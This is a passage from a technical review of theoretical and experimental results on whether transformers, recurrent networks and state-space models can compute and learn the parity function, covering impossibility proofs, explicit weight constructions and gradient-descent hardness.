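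Even the exact average of the bits doesn't determine their parity. An average of 0.5 means 20 ones at length 40, which is even, but 21 ones at length 42, which is odd. The network must therefore also use the length. A rule learned at length 40 for turning averages into answers only has to switch between 0 and 1 each time the average rises by 0.025, but at length 500 the rule has to switch each time it rises by 0.002.

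### Hard attention

The first proofs about transformers and parity used a simplified model called hard attention, in which each attention head copies the value at the single position with the highest score. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that no transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads computes parity at every length. Like the 1984 proof, it works by fixing some of the input bits.

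Hahn proved that a transformer's output on long enough strings can be made to depend on at most *c* bits by fixing a small share of the bits, say 10 percent, and leaving the rest free. The share can be as small as one likes, and *c* does not grow with the length. Hahn chooses fixed bits that attract high attention scores, so that each head in the first layer can attend to only a few positions. This limits the first layer enough that it can be merged into the next, and the argument repeats until no layers remain. On strings with these fixed bits, the output does not depend on almost any of the free bits, so by the pairing argument the transformer is right exactly half the time.

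The constant *c* can be enormous. For each layer, the proof replaces *c* with *c*(2^*c* *kH* + 1), where *H* is the number of heads and *k* here is a number that the proof needs to be large. Even with *k* and *H* both equal to 1, *c* grows from 1 to 3, then 27, then 3.6 billion after three layers. The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and with constants this large it rules out nothing at length 500. Hahn also points out that for any maximum length, some transformer computes parity perfectly up to that length.

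Parity is hard for such a network because no small set of bits is enough to determine it. Checking that a string consists only of 1s is easier, because one head can look for a 0 and reject the string if it finds one.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved more generally that every language recognised by a hard-attention transformer of this kind is in AC0. Each head copies one value, so after a fixed number of layers the value at a position depends on a fixed number of symbols and positions. This leaves only polynomially many possible values, which a shallow circuit of polynomial size can store in tables. The circuit finds the highest-scoring position by comparing the scores of every pair of positions in parallel.

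Hahn's argument finds special strings on which a hard-attention transformer fails to compute parity. Because hard-attention transformers can only compute functions in AC0, Håstad's theorem implies that their accuracy on uniformly random strings also approaches 50 percent as the strings get longer.

What a model can compute depends on how its heads handle tied scores. In the model above, the head copies only the leftmost tied position. Hao and colleagues also studied a version that averages all tied positions. If every position ties, this version computes the fraction of 1s, so it can recognise strings in which at least half the bits are 1s, a task outside AC0. An earlier proof showed that everything this version can recognise is in TC0.

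### The effect of one symbol under softmax

Real transformers use soft attention. Softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so every position contributes something. Hahn proved that in these networks, changing one input symbol changes the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length *n*. The constant depends on the network's weights and number of layers.

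The proof limits how much weight a single position can get. If all scores lie between −*A* and *A*, no position among *n* can have a weight above

e^*A* / (e^*A* + (*n* − 1)e^(−*A*))

With scores between −1 and 1, one position can receive at most 16 percent of the attention weight at length 40 and 1.5 percent at length 500. With scores between −3 and 3, the limits are 91 percent and 45 percent, so a network with moderately large scores can still focus on one position among 500. For any fixed range of scores, though, the limit eventually shrinks like 1/*n*, and the same reasoning shows that this shrinkage carries through each layer.

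Flipping one bit reverses the parity, so a network whose output barely changes when one bit flips must give nearly the same probabilities to two strings with opposite answers. Hahn concluded that such a network's cross-entropy, the average log-loss of its predictions, approaches the value for guessing. The result does not limit accuracy. Hahn explains that limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would be very hard to prove, because they would settle a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

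In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) nevertheless concluded from the lemma that transformers cannot predict parity accurately on long strings. That does not follow, because a network that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.1 percent has an accuracy of 100 percent, even though its cross-entropy is close to that of guessing.

### Transformers that compute parity

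*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives the weights of a two-layer transformer with soft attention that computes parity correctly for strings of any length, though with low confidence.

To compute parity, the network in their construction only needs to find the position whose number equals the count of 1s in the string and read whether that number is odd or even. The parity is 1 exactly when the number is odd. For example, 10110 contains three 1s, and position 3 is odd, so the parity is 1.

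The network adds a marker before the string, at position 0, and uses it to produce the answer. Each position *i* carries two extra numbers, *i*/*n* and an alternating sign, +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones. Here *n* includes the marker. The first attention layer averages over all positions to get *k*/*n*, and it gets 1/*n* from the marker. Each position then compares its own number with the count by computing

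[max(0, *k* − *i* − 1) − 2 max(0, *k* − *i*) + max(0, *k* − *i* + 1)] / *n*

The first layer computes a value that is 1/*n* when *i* equals *k* and 0 everywhere else. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The network subtracts one result from the other, and the sign of the difference gives the parity.

For even *n*, the size of the difference is 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* is a constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. With *c* = 1, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 50.02 percent at *n* = 40 and 50.00015 percent at *n* = 500. Chiang and Cholak programmed the network and found perfect accuracy on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits, although on the longer strings its cross-entropy was almost as high as guessing would give.

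They also showed that layer normalization can make the network confident, because it rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread and so can enlarge even a tiny signal to full size. In practice, programmers add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a signal of 0.000006 grows only to about 0.002, and Hahn's limit applies again.

The construction requires very precise weights. If the weight that carries the count *k* is 1.01 instead of 1, the network selects the position closest to 1.01*k*. This is still *k* when *k* is below 50, so the answer is right. From 51 to 149 it is a neighbouring position of the opposite parity, so the answer is wrong. Above 150 the answer is right again, until about 250. On random strings, where about half the bits are 1s, the network would be perfect at length 40, near 50 percent at length 100, wrong almost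 every time at length 200, right almost every time at length 400 and near 50 percent again at length 500. Chiang and Cholak plotted accuracy and cross-entropy against this weight, and both changed so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble finding the correct value.

Their positional encoding is also unusual in that *i*/*n* depends on the length of the whole string. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence. They showed that a network can compute any function of its input length by averaging a suitable encoding that depends only on the position. For example, if the positions carry the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, the average over the first *n* positions is *n*. In their three-layer transformer, the first two layers give position *k* the highest score, and the third layer uses a function of the length to magnify the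 difference. The weighted average of the alternating signs is then positive for even counts and negative for odd ones. The construction works only if every position can attend to all the others, and there is no stated limit on how fast its encoding grows.

Language models usually use causal masking, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of algorithms written directly into transformer weights, gives a two-layer construction for parity that works with causal masking and needs no positional encoding apart from a special marker at the start. But it uses hard attention and layer normalization without the usual small constant in the denominator, and standard gradient-based training can use neither.

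### One layer is not enough

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity, whatever its number of heads, positional encoding or numerical precision. Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes it with two layers, so the minimum is two.

The proof starts from the last position, where a one-layer transformer produces its answer. If the last bit is fixed, each other position contributes to an attention head an amount that depends only on its own bit, so the sum of the weights and the sum of the weighted values are both linear in the bits. Each head outputs the second sum divided by the first. The rest of the network has a fixed size and only adds, multiplies by constants, replaces negative numbers with 0 and compares the results.

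A theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg on formulas about real numbers then allows the whole computation to be written as polynomial inequalities in the bits, whose number and degrees do not grow with the length. Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has an average sensitivity of at most about √*n*, ignoring powers of log *n*. The network's answer can change only if one of the signs changes, so its average sensitivity is also at most about √*n*, while that of parity is *n*.

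A one-layer transformer can reach this level of sensitivity, since it can compute majority by comparing the average of the bits with one half.

By the pairing argument, this limits accuracy to at most (1 + *I*)/2, where *I* is the share of strings on which flipping a given bit changes the model's answer. Averaged over the bits, *I* equals the average sensitivity divided by *n*, so a one-layer transformer's accuracy must approach 50 percent as strings get longer. A function as sensitive as majority can score at most 56.3 percent on parity at length 40 and 51.8 percent at length 500. The bound for one-layer transformers is looser because it includes powers of log *n*.

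### A construction closer to real transformers

In the same paper, Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe a four-layer transformer for parity that avoids the unusual features of the earlier constructions. It uses soft attention, works with or without causal masking, and needs no layer normalization. Its positional encoding does not depend on the length of the string and grows no faster than a power of the position. The main part uses three layers and works if the string contains at least one 1 but not too many.

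In the first of these layers, the last position gives weight 1 to each 1 in the string and weight α/*n* to each 0, where α is a small constant. It uses these weights to compute γ = 10/(1 + ρ), where ρ = α(1/*k* − 1/*n*) and *k* is the number of 1s. The value of γ depends on *k* and lies between 5 and 10.

The next layer computes the average of *i*¹⁰ over all positions, weighted by *i* to the power γ. For long strings the result is close to *n*¹⁰(γ + 1)/(γ + 11), which is a function of the length multiplied by a function of the count. The network uses this product in the next step and could not compute it exactly with its ordinary feedforward units.

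The last of the three layers uses the product to give each position a score. Position *k* gets the highest score, which exceeds every other by an amount of order *n*⁶. Almost all the attention goes to that position, so the weighted average of the alternating signs is within 0.1 of +1 for an even count or −1 for an odd one.

An extra layer at the start handles strings with no 1s or too many. It divides the positions into an even number of groups and adds a single 1 to each group, so that every group contains at least one 1. Separate attention heads then process the groups in parallel. The extra 1s don't change the overall parity because there is an even number of them. With two groups, 10110 becomes 10010 (its even positions plus an extra 1) and 11100 (its odd positions plus an extra 1). Their parities are 0 and 1, which add to 1, the parity of 10110.

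This network's output stays large as strings grow, unlike that of Chiang and Cholak's network. Hahn's limit does not apply because it assumes that the scores stay within a fixed range, and here the positional encoding and the scores grow with string length.

The table compares the four constructions.

| Construction | Layers | Attention | Position information | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
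| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Soft | Depends on the length of the string | Marker must see the whole string |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Soft | Independent of length, with no limit on growth | Every position must see all others |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | Hard | Only a marker at the start | Layer normalization without the usual constant |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Soft | Independent of length, grows like a power of the position | None of the above |

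Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that the limited growth of their encoding makes the network practical at realistic lengths. The numbers are still very large at length 500, where *n*¹⁰ is about 10²⁷. The winning score leads by about *n*⁶, but the terms in the scores can be about *n*⁹. Ignoring constant factors, the arithmetic must therefore be accurate to about one part in *n*³, or one part in 125 million at length 500. A 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to only about one part in 17 million, so a working version at that length would probably need 64-bit numbers. The proof does not settle whether two or three layers are enough under the same conditions.

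### Recurrent networks and the sign of the multiplier

A recurrent network can compute parity without counting the 1s, because it takes one step per bit and can store the state of the two-state machine directly. Let *h* be the stored parity and *x* the next bit. The new parity is 1 exactly when *h* + *x* equals 1. The network can check this with two threshold units, one that switches on when the sum is at least 1 and one that switches on when it is 2, by subtracting the second from the first. The same weights work at every step, so they work at every length. Flipping one early bit reverses the final state however long the string is, which Hahn contrasts with soft attention.

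A linear recurrence updates its state without threshold units. If the state is a single number *h*, the recurrence replaces *h* with *ah* + *b* when it reads a 1, where *a* and *b* are constants. Let the distinct values *u* and *v* stand for even and odd. A 1 must swap them, so *au* + *b* = *v* and *av* + *b* = *u*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a*(*u* − *v*) = −(*u* − *v*), so *a* must be −1. A 0 must leave both values unchanged, which requires a multiplier of 1.

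A network might still use more than two values. Khavari and colleagues (2025), in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, show why this does not rescue a positive multiplier. Their proof, adapted from Grazzi and colleagues, follows the state on a string of 1s only. After *k* steps it is

*a*^*k* *h*₀ + *b*(1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*k*−1))

where *h*₀ is the starting state. If *a* is between 0 and 1, this approaches a fixed value. With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 1 and *h*₀ = 0, it approaches 10, and each step is a tenth smaller than the one before. In 32-bit arithmetic the state stops changing after roughly 140 steps. From then on the network gives the same answer after every further 1, although the right answer alternates. If *a* is greater than 1, the state grows until it exceeds the range of the number format. If *a* is exactly 1, the state either stays constant or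 counts, and a counter eventually becomes too large for the format to record another 1.

A network can count over long sequences in practice, since a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every count up to about 16.8 million. But later layers must convert the count to parity. The output of an ordinary feedforward network of fixed size can switch between 0 and 1 only a limited number of times as the count rises, so this step eventually fails too.

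Grazzi and colleagues proved the general condition for linear recurrences whose state is a list of numbers. Such a recurrence multiplies its state by a matrix that may depend on the current symbol. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches the state along one direction. With finite precision and a finite number of layers, a linear recurrence can compute parity at every length only if, in at least one layer and for at least one input, the matrix has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. A non-real eigenvalue corresponds to a rotation.

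Standard Mamba fails the condition because it computes its multipliers as exponentials, which puts them between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues allowed multipliers from −1 to 1, which makes possible the update that parity requires.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a negative multiplier must also depend on the input. For example, a layer could multiply its state by −1 at every step, regardless of the input, and add 1 whenever it reads a 1. On a string of only 1s, its state alternates between 1 and 0, which matches the parity. On other strings, its state is the number of 1s at alternate positions minus the number at the positions in between. This difference is odd exactly when the total count is, but it can be any whole number, so the layer is still counting.

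In a state-space model with diagonal matrices, each number in the state has its own multiplier. Khavari and colleagues proved that such a model cannot compute parity by combining a layer whose multipliers can be negative but don't depend on the input with a layer whose multipliers depend on the input but are always positive. A single layer must have a multiplier that both depends on the input and can be negative.

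Even a recurrence that meets the condition needs a very accurate multiplier. If the multiplier is −0.99 instead of −1, the difference between the two states shrinks to 67 percent of its original size after forty 1s and to 0.7 percent after 500. Chung and colleagues also proved that a linear recurrence that preserves both states exactly cannot correct small errors in the direction that separates them. Nonlinear networks can correct these errors.

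### What the proofs leave open

These impossibility results show that a given kind of network must fail on long enough strings, and the length at which it fails depends on its size, the size of its weights and its precision. A hard-attention transformer, a one-layer transformer or a linear recurrence with positive multipliers could still, in principle, be right on every string of up to 500 bits. A proof that a network must eventually fail therefore does not explain why a trained one drops to 50 percent just beyond length 40.

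The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Chiang and Cholak separate three questions: whether a network can recognise parity, whether it can do so with low cross-entropy, and whether it can learn to. Their transformer without layer normalization is perfectly accurate but has poor cross-entropy. Adding layer normalization, with no constant added to the variance, gives low cross-entropy too. But when they trained transformers from random weights, with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings, none learned parity in any of the many settings they tried.

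## Proofs and experiments about learning parity by gradient descent

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, so whether a network finds weights that compute parity depends on this method. The training program measures the network's error with a loss function and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. Gradient descent works when small steps towards the right rule lower the loss, but almost no such steps lower it for parity on strings of one fixed length.

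### Why the training signal is weak

The label here is +1 for even strings and −1 for odd ones. If a model ignores a bit, the product of its output and the label averages exactly zero over uniformly random strings, by the pairing argument. With squared-error loss, its average loss is therefore 1 plus the average square of its output. A model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1, while a model that correctly computes the parity of 40 of 41 bits and outputs +1 or −1 has a loss of 2, so gradient descent pushes the second model away from the partial rule it has learned.

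Real networks read every bit, so the signal in their gradients is not exactly zero. But the labels affect the gradient for each weight only through the average of the label times the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the part of the rate that depends on all the bits jointly contributes to this average, and that part is usually tiny in a network with random weights.

Short strings in the training set give gradient descent the signal it otherwise lacks. At length 1 the label is the bit itself, which almost any network can learn. At every greater length, the label is the parity of all the bits before the last, flipped if the last bit is 1. A network that reads the bits in order and has learned ten-bit strings therefore needs only one more step to handle eleven-bit strings. If lengths 1 to 40 are equally common, learning each new length raises training accuracy by 1.25 percentage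 points. But a network can also fit short strings with shortcuts that work only at particular lengths, such as a table of counts. Including short strings therefore makes the training range easier to learn without ensuring that the network generalizes to longer strings.

A starter problem from OpenAI, discussed in *LSTM XOR*, isolates this effect. The reader trains an LSTM on 100,000 random strings of length 50, then on 100,000 strings whose lengths vary from 1 to 50, and explains the difference in results. The first set contains about one in 11 billion of the possible strings, and a rule that uses only some of the bits does no better than chance on it. The second has about 2,000 strings at each length, enough to include nearly every string of up to eight bits.

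Parity is also easier to learn when 0s and 1s are not equally common, because a model that ignores a few bits can then beat chance, and each extra bit it uses improves its score. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parity efficiently when the inputs are not uniform.

### The hardness theorem for hidden subsets

The strongest impossibility proofs concern the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose a random subset of *d* bits and trained a network to find its parity. The network had one hidden layer of 10*d* ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A layer of this width can compute the parity of any subset, but learning slowed as *d* grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than chance in reasonable time.

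Their theorem explains this by bounding how much the gradient depends on the hidden subset. It assumes that the candidate functions are mutually uncorrelated, the loss is the squared loss or a standard classification loss, and the gradient of the network's output has an average squared length of at most *G*². If the target is chosen at random from *N* candidates, the variance of the gradient across targets is then at most *G*²/*N*. This is because the target affects the gradient only through a correlation, and a bounded function can correlate noticeably with only a few of *N* mutually uncorrelated functions. There are 2^*d* subsets of *d* bits, so at 30 bits the bound is *G*² divided by about a billion. For any architecture, the gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct.

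A bound on the gradient at each point does not yet limit the result of training. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, restate a theorem by Wies and colleagues that does. Its conditions are these:

- The target is the parity of *k* of the *d* bits, drawn at random from all subsets of that size, and the inputs are uniformly random.
- The model is differentiable, and its gradients grow no faster than a power of *d*.
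- The learner sees only the gradient of the average squared loss, with an error of order e^(−*d*/3).
- The learner may ask for the gradient a number of times that grows no faster than a power of *d*.

The final model's error rate over all strings is then at least one half minus a term of order e^(−*d*), except with a probability of order e^(−*d*/3). At 100 bits, ignoring constants, the permitted error in the gradient is about three parts in a quadrillion, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Kim and Suzuki correct the original paper by pointing out that the theorem guarantees only that some pattern of gradient errors makes learning fail, not that every pattern does. They also extend the result from averages over all possible inputs to averages over a finite training set.

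The theorem does not apply to a learner that can examine individual examples. If 10110 has the label 1, then an odd number of the positions 1, 3 and 4 belong to the hidden subset. Each example gives one linear equation of this kind, and slightly more than *d* examples usually determine the subset. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it in about *d*³ steps, or a million for 100 bits. It works by combining equations from different examples, and these separate equations are lost when a gradient averages over the examples.

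According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), the variance bound alone does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Specially built networks can do this when they train on small batches. Ordinary networks are not built that way, and the reconstruction relies on Gaussian elimination, which fails if even a small share of the labels is wrong.

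### What carries over when no subset is hidden

Fifty bits have about 126 trillion subsets of size 25 but only one of size 50. Whole-string parity has one candidate subset, so *N* is 1 and the bound *G*²/*N* rules out nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the difficulty in their problem comes from the random choice of subset, and that a suitable LSTM can solve full parity. Their theorem therefore can't explain why a transformer fails on the whole-string task.

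The lack of credit for partial rules does carry over to full parity, because it holds for every fixed subset of the bits, including all of them. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, in practice, full parity is no easier to learn with gradient methods than the parity of a smaller subset. But a proof that one fixed function is hard to learn must refer to a particular network and training algorithm, since some algorithm could start from the right answer.

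Gradient descent can also stall where the loss is flat, without being stuck in a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse although better settings exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) treats full parity in a network laid out as a binary tree, where each node can compute the parity of its two inputs. It proves that there are no bad local minima among the solutions with the smallest weights. The paper still describes a state in which the network has "halfway" learned the target, and cautions that learning is not easy.

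### How the starting weights decide the outcome

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network's starting weights can determine whether gradient descent learns full parity. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on strings of fixed length *d*. If each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal chance (Rademacher initialization), the network learns full parity perfectly in a number of steps that grows like a power of *d*, but it doesn't learn at all if the weights start from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

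The ±1 weights work because they make each unit count the number of positions, *m*, where the bit and the weight differ. If the bits are also written as +1 and −1, the unit's weighted sum is *d* − 2*m*. Flipping any bit changes *m* by one and also flips the parity, so the right answer alternates as the sum runs through *d*, *d* − 2, *d* − 4 and so on. The hidden layer starts with the information that the counting network of 1985 had to learn. At 50 bits, the average product of such a unit's output and the label has a magnitude of about 0.057, which is small but easy to measure. With Gaussian weights, nearly every string gives a different sum, and the order of the sums has no simple relation to parity.

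Abbe and colleagues prove that a network with frozen ±1 hidden weights gives the right answer on every string after one full gradient step on its output layer. For strings of *d* bits, the network needs on the order of *d*⁴ hidden units, or *d*² if each unit's output is capped at 5. At 50 bits that is roughly 6 million or 2,500 units, ignoring constants.

The proof for Gaussian weights compares the gradient from the true labels with the gradient that coin-flip labels would give. The average squared difference between them shrinks exponentially with *d*. Abbe and colleagues assume that a little random noise enters each training step, and this noise hides the difference, so the network trains as if its labels were random. If the squared difference stays below ε, then after *T* steps with noise of size τ the accuracy is at most

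1/2 + *T*√ε / (2τ)

With ε = 10⁻²⁰ and τ = 0.001, a million steps can raise the accuracy to at most 55 percent. The argument works only for the correlation loss, which is minus the product of label and output. However, measurements suggested that the hinge loss, a common classification loss, behaves similarly.

Their experiments used a deeper network with three hidden layers on 50-bit strings, with the hinge loss and seven seeds. They started from ±1 weights and added Gaussian noise, and accuracy fell as the noise grew. Some learning remained at a noise level of 0.1 or 0.2, but not on longer strings. Setting some of the ±1 weights to 0 prevented learning, as did drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. The ±1 start is thus a special case, and Gaussian initial weights are closer to common practice. Both networks take inputs of a fixed length, so these results do not test length generalization.

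### Progress that accuracy does not show

Barak and colleagues observed the plateaus at chance when training networks on the parity of hidden subsets of two to four bits among 10, 20 or 30. They tested fifteen network configurations with several losses, starting distributions and batch sizes. In every combination, at least a fifth of the runs solved the task within 100,000 steps for some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly like *n*^*k*, where *n* is the length of the string and *k* the size of the subset. That many steps is feasible for small subsets but not for the parity of all the bits in a 50-bit string.

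Experiments suggest that training does not spend the plateau searching at random for the right subset. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Wider networks did not learn faster in the way that a random search would with more simultaneous guesses.

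Barak and colleagues analyzed a simplified network that can make progress in training while its accuracy barely changes. Suppose it divides 300 bits into three blocks of 100, adds up the weighted bits in each block and multiplies the three sums. Only one bit in each block matters, and all weights start at 1. The average gradient on the irrelevant weights is zero, so they stay at 1. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, slowly at first and then explosively. After two thirds of the training time needed for perfect accuracy, the relevant weights have tripled, but the network is right on only 50.2 percent of strings because the sum of the other 99 bits in each block usually outweighs the relevant bit.

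In experiments with ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while accuracy was flat. It behaved differently when the same network was trained on random labels, so a control run on random labels is a practical way to find out whether a network at 50 percent accuracy is learning.

Two papers from October 2026 look for early progress in models' answers instead of their weights. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) trained small transformers on running parity for strings of 11 bits. The 16 runs in the main experiment shared one training set of 1,280 random draws from the 2,048 possible strings. Ma counted a string as correct only if all twelve outputs were right (the first is always 0), and timed each run by the first epoch (pass through the training data) at which at least 80 percent of strings were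 correct.

Twenty epochs before that point, the whole-string score averaged 39.4 percent, while single outputs were already right 88.6 percent of the time on average. The outputs' confidence had also risen at the same pace as their accuracy. Part of the apparent jump comes from the scoring, since twelve independent answers that are each right 88.6 percent of the time would all be right for only 23 percent of strings. The accuracy of single outputs showed progress that the whole-string score hid, so this is a milder case than the plateaus of Barak and colleagues.

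In the companion paper, *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026), Ma arranged a network's answers at one output position in a table, with a row for each setting of the first five bits and a column for each setting of the other six. For true parity, every row is either one fixed pattern or its opposite. A number similar to the rank of a matrix measures how many different patterns the rows contain. This number began to change first during training, then the patterns moved towards those of parity, and accuracy improved last. At the outputs that depend on the most bits, the change came while the network still predicted them poorly.

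Training on running parity helps a network in the same way as training on short strings, because the early outputs depend on few bits. The table shows this effect in the training-set size at which about half of Ma's transformers reached 80 percent accuracy on unseen strings within 120 epochs.

| Bits in the string | Possible strings | Training strings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,048 | about 1,100 |
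| 15 | 32,768 | about 2,600 |
| 19 | 524,288 | about 9,300 |
| 23 | 8.4 million | about 30,000 (estimate) |

When trained on only 64 strings of 11 bits, the transformers answered every training string correctly and made confident predictions on new ones, but those predictions were 50 percent accurate at the later outputs. They had learned the training data and a wrong rule for new strings.

After first reaching 80 percent accuracy, all 16 runs fell below 50 percent and later climbed back above 80. The outputs that depend on the most bits became inaccurate first. A score from a single moment in training can therefore understate what a transformer has learned, or will learn with more steps. A convolutional network needed about a third as many training strings and stayed accurate.

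Recurrent networks trained on running parity can also improve abruptly. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) found that, after enough training, the networks suddenly began to answer perfectly at any length. They attribute this to the merging of the networks' internal states, which they interpret as the construction of a finite-state machine.

A model at 50 percent accuracy during training may thus be making steady progress, may have memorised examples, or may be learning nothing, as has been proved for the Gaussian networks of Abbe and colleagues.

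### Sharp minima in transformers

Transformers have a further difficulty, which is that training can miss solutions that exist. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) define sharpness as the average squared change in a transformer's output when a small random nudge moves all its weights except the positional encodings. A solution with high sharpness occupies a tiny region of weight space, so training with small errors misses it.

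They proved that if the output is always +1 or −1 and the network is more than twelve times as wide as it is deep, the sharpness on long strings is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the length. As strings grow, this bound goes to 0 for majority and for a function that returns the first bit, but for parity it stays near 1, however small the nudge. An output that falls from ±1 to 0 has a squared change of 1, so on long enough strings even a tiny nudge makes a parity transformer lose much of its answer.

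The fragility comes from layer normalization, which has to magnify the small effect that a single bit has on attention's output. Hahn and Rofin show that as strings get longer, any transformer that computes parity needs either larger weights or stronger magnification by layer normalization. Strong magnification also enlarges any error in the weights. Chiang and Cholak's construction failed in this way when one weight was 1.01 instead of 1.

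A transformer trained on short strings could therefore come very close to a general solution and still fail on longer ones, because even the slightest deviation causes failure when the strings are long enough. But the theorem doesn't give that length, so we can't use it to predict failure at length 41. It applies to transformers without causal masking, and it describes the solutions but not how training approaches them.

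Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training transformers at single lengths from 4 to 30. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and barely changed for majority, the first bit and the mean. In 39 successful runs at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss dropped to 0. They discarded runs that did not converge, so the measurements describe only the solutions that training found.

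They also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labeled by a random function. On the remaining strings, the networks followed a function less sensitive than the true one, and a transformer fitted to that function had a flatter minimum. If training favors flat minima, it will tend to produce networks that label unseen strings with functions unlike parity.

The bias towards insensitive functions is present before training starts. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer has some strings on which no single flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, because flipping a bit always changes it. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares random transformers with random recurrent networks.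 On five-bit strings, a function drawn uniformly at random is parity less than once in two billion draws, but LSTMs with random weights compute parity far more often. Even with 12 layers, random transformers are much more biased towards insensitive functions than one-layer recurrent networks.

### Solving parity by guessing weights

Researchers in the 1990s used parity on long strings to test whether recurrent networks could remember information over many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, showed that small recurrent networks could pass this test without any learning. They drew every weight at random between −100 and 100, checked whether the network classified 100 training strings of 500 to 600 symbols correctly, and redrew the weights if it did not. The probability of classifying all 100 strings correctly by guessing is about one in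 10³⁰.

A network with one hidden unit passed after 2,906 draws on average, and one with ten hidden units after 2,797. Without connections from the hidden units to themselves, the larger network needed only 250. The networks classified all 100 test strings correctly. Earlier learning methods had done worse on shorter strings. Simulated annealing, which searches by making random changes and gradually becomes more selective, needed about 810,000 trials on strings of 25 to 50 symbols. A more recent method needed 3,400 trials on strings of 250 to 500 symbols and got 12 percent of them wrong.

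Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, explain that random guessing succeeds because many different weight settings compute parity and their exact values hardly matter. The earlier recurrent networks therefore failed because of how they were trained. In transformers, by contrast, Hahn and Rofin found that solutions are isolated. Guessing took 41,400 draws when the inputs contained noise, so its success depended partly on clean symbols.

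The authors conclude that a task an architecture can solve by guessing is not a convincing benchmark for that architecture, though it may still be useful for another. Perfect accuracy on 500 bits is therefore weak evidence that a small recurrent network can learn long-range dependencies in general.

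## Transformers trained on short strings and tested on longer ones

Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives no length at which a trained transformer must fail. In experiments, transformers that must answer without writing out intermediate steps can reach 100 percent accuracy at the training lengths and fall to chance on strings a few bits longer. The best transformer in the Chomsky-hierarchy study averaged 52.0 percent on strings of 41 to 500 bits. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for the same lengths with the Transformer-XL encoding. The best of three seeds averaged 52.3 percent and the mean was 50.1, while a recurrent network reached 100 at best and 98.9 on average.

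### Three programs and how they break

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) wrote parity programs by hand in ALTA, a programming language with a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights. They compared how the compiled transformers fail with how trained transformers fail. The compiled transformers use the same weights in every layer, and the number of layers can depend on the input.

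The Sum + Modulo program needs a single layer. A marker stands before the string, and one attention head gives equal weight to the marker and every 1, and none to the 0s. The head averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere, so a string with *k* ones gives 1/(*k* + 1). For 10110, which has three 1s, the result is 1/4. The feedforward part then looks up whether the count is odd.

The other two programs are sequential. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first position is finished. In every layer, the position whose left neighbour has just finished replaces its bit with the parity of that neighbour's value and its own. On 10110 the values become 11110, 11010, 11010 and finally 11011, which is the running parity. A string of *N* bits takes *N* − 1 layers. The Sequential (Absolute) program finds the left neighbour by its position number, so position 7 attends to the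 position labelled 6. In Sequential (Relative), the head always attends one place to the left and needs no labels.

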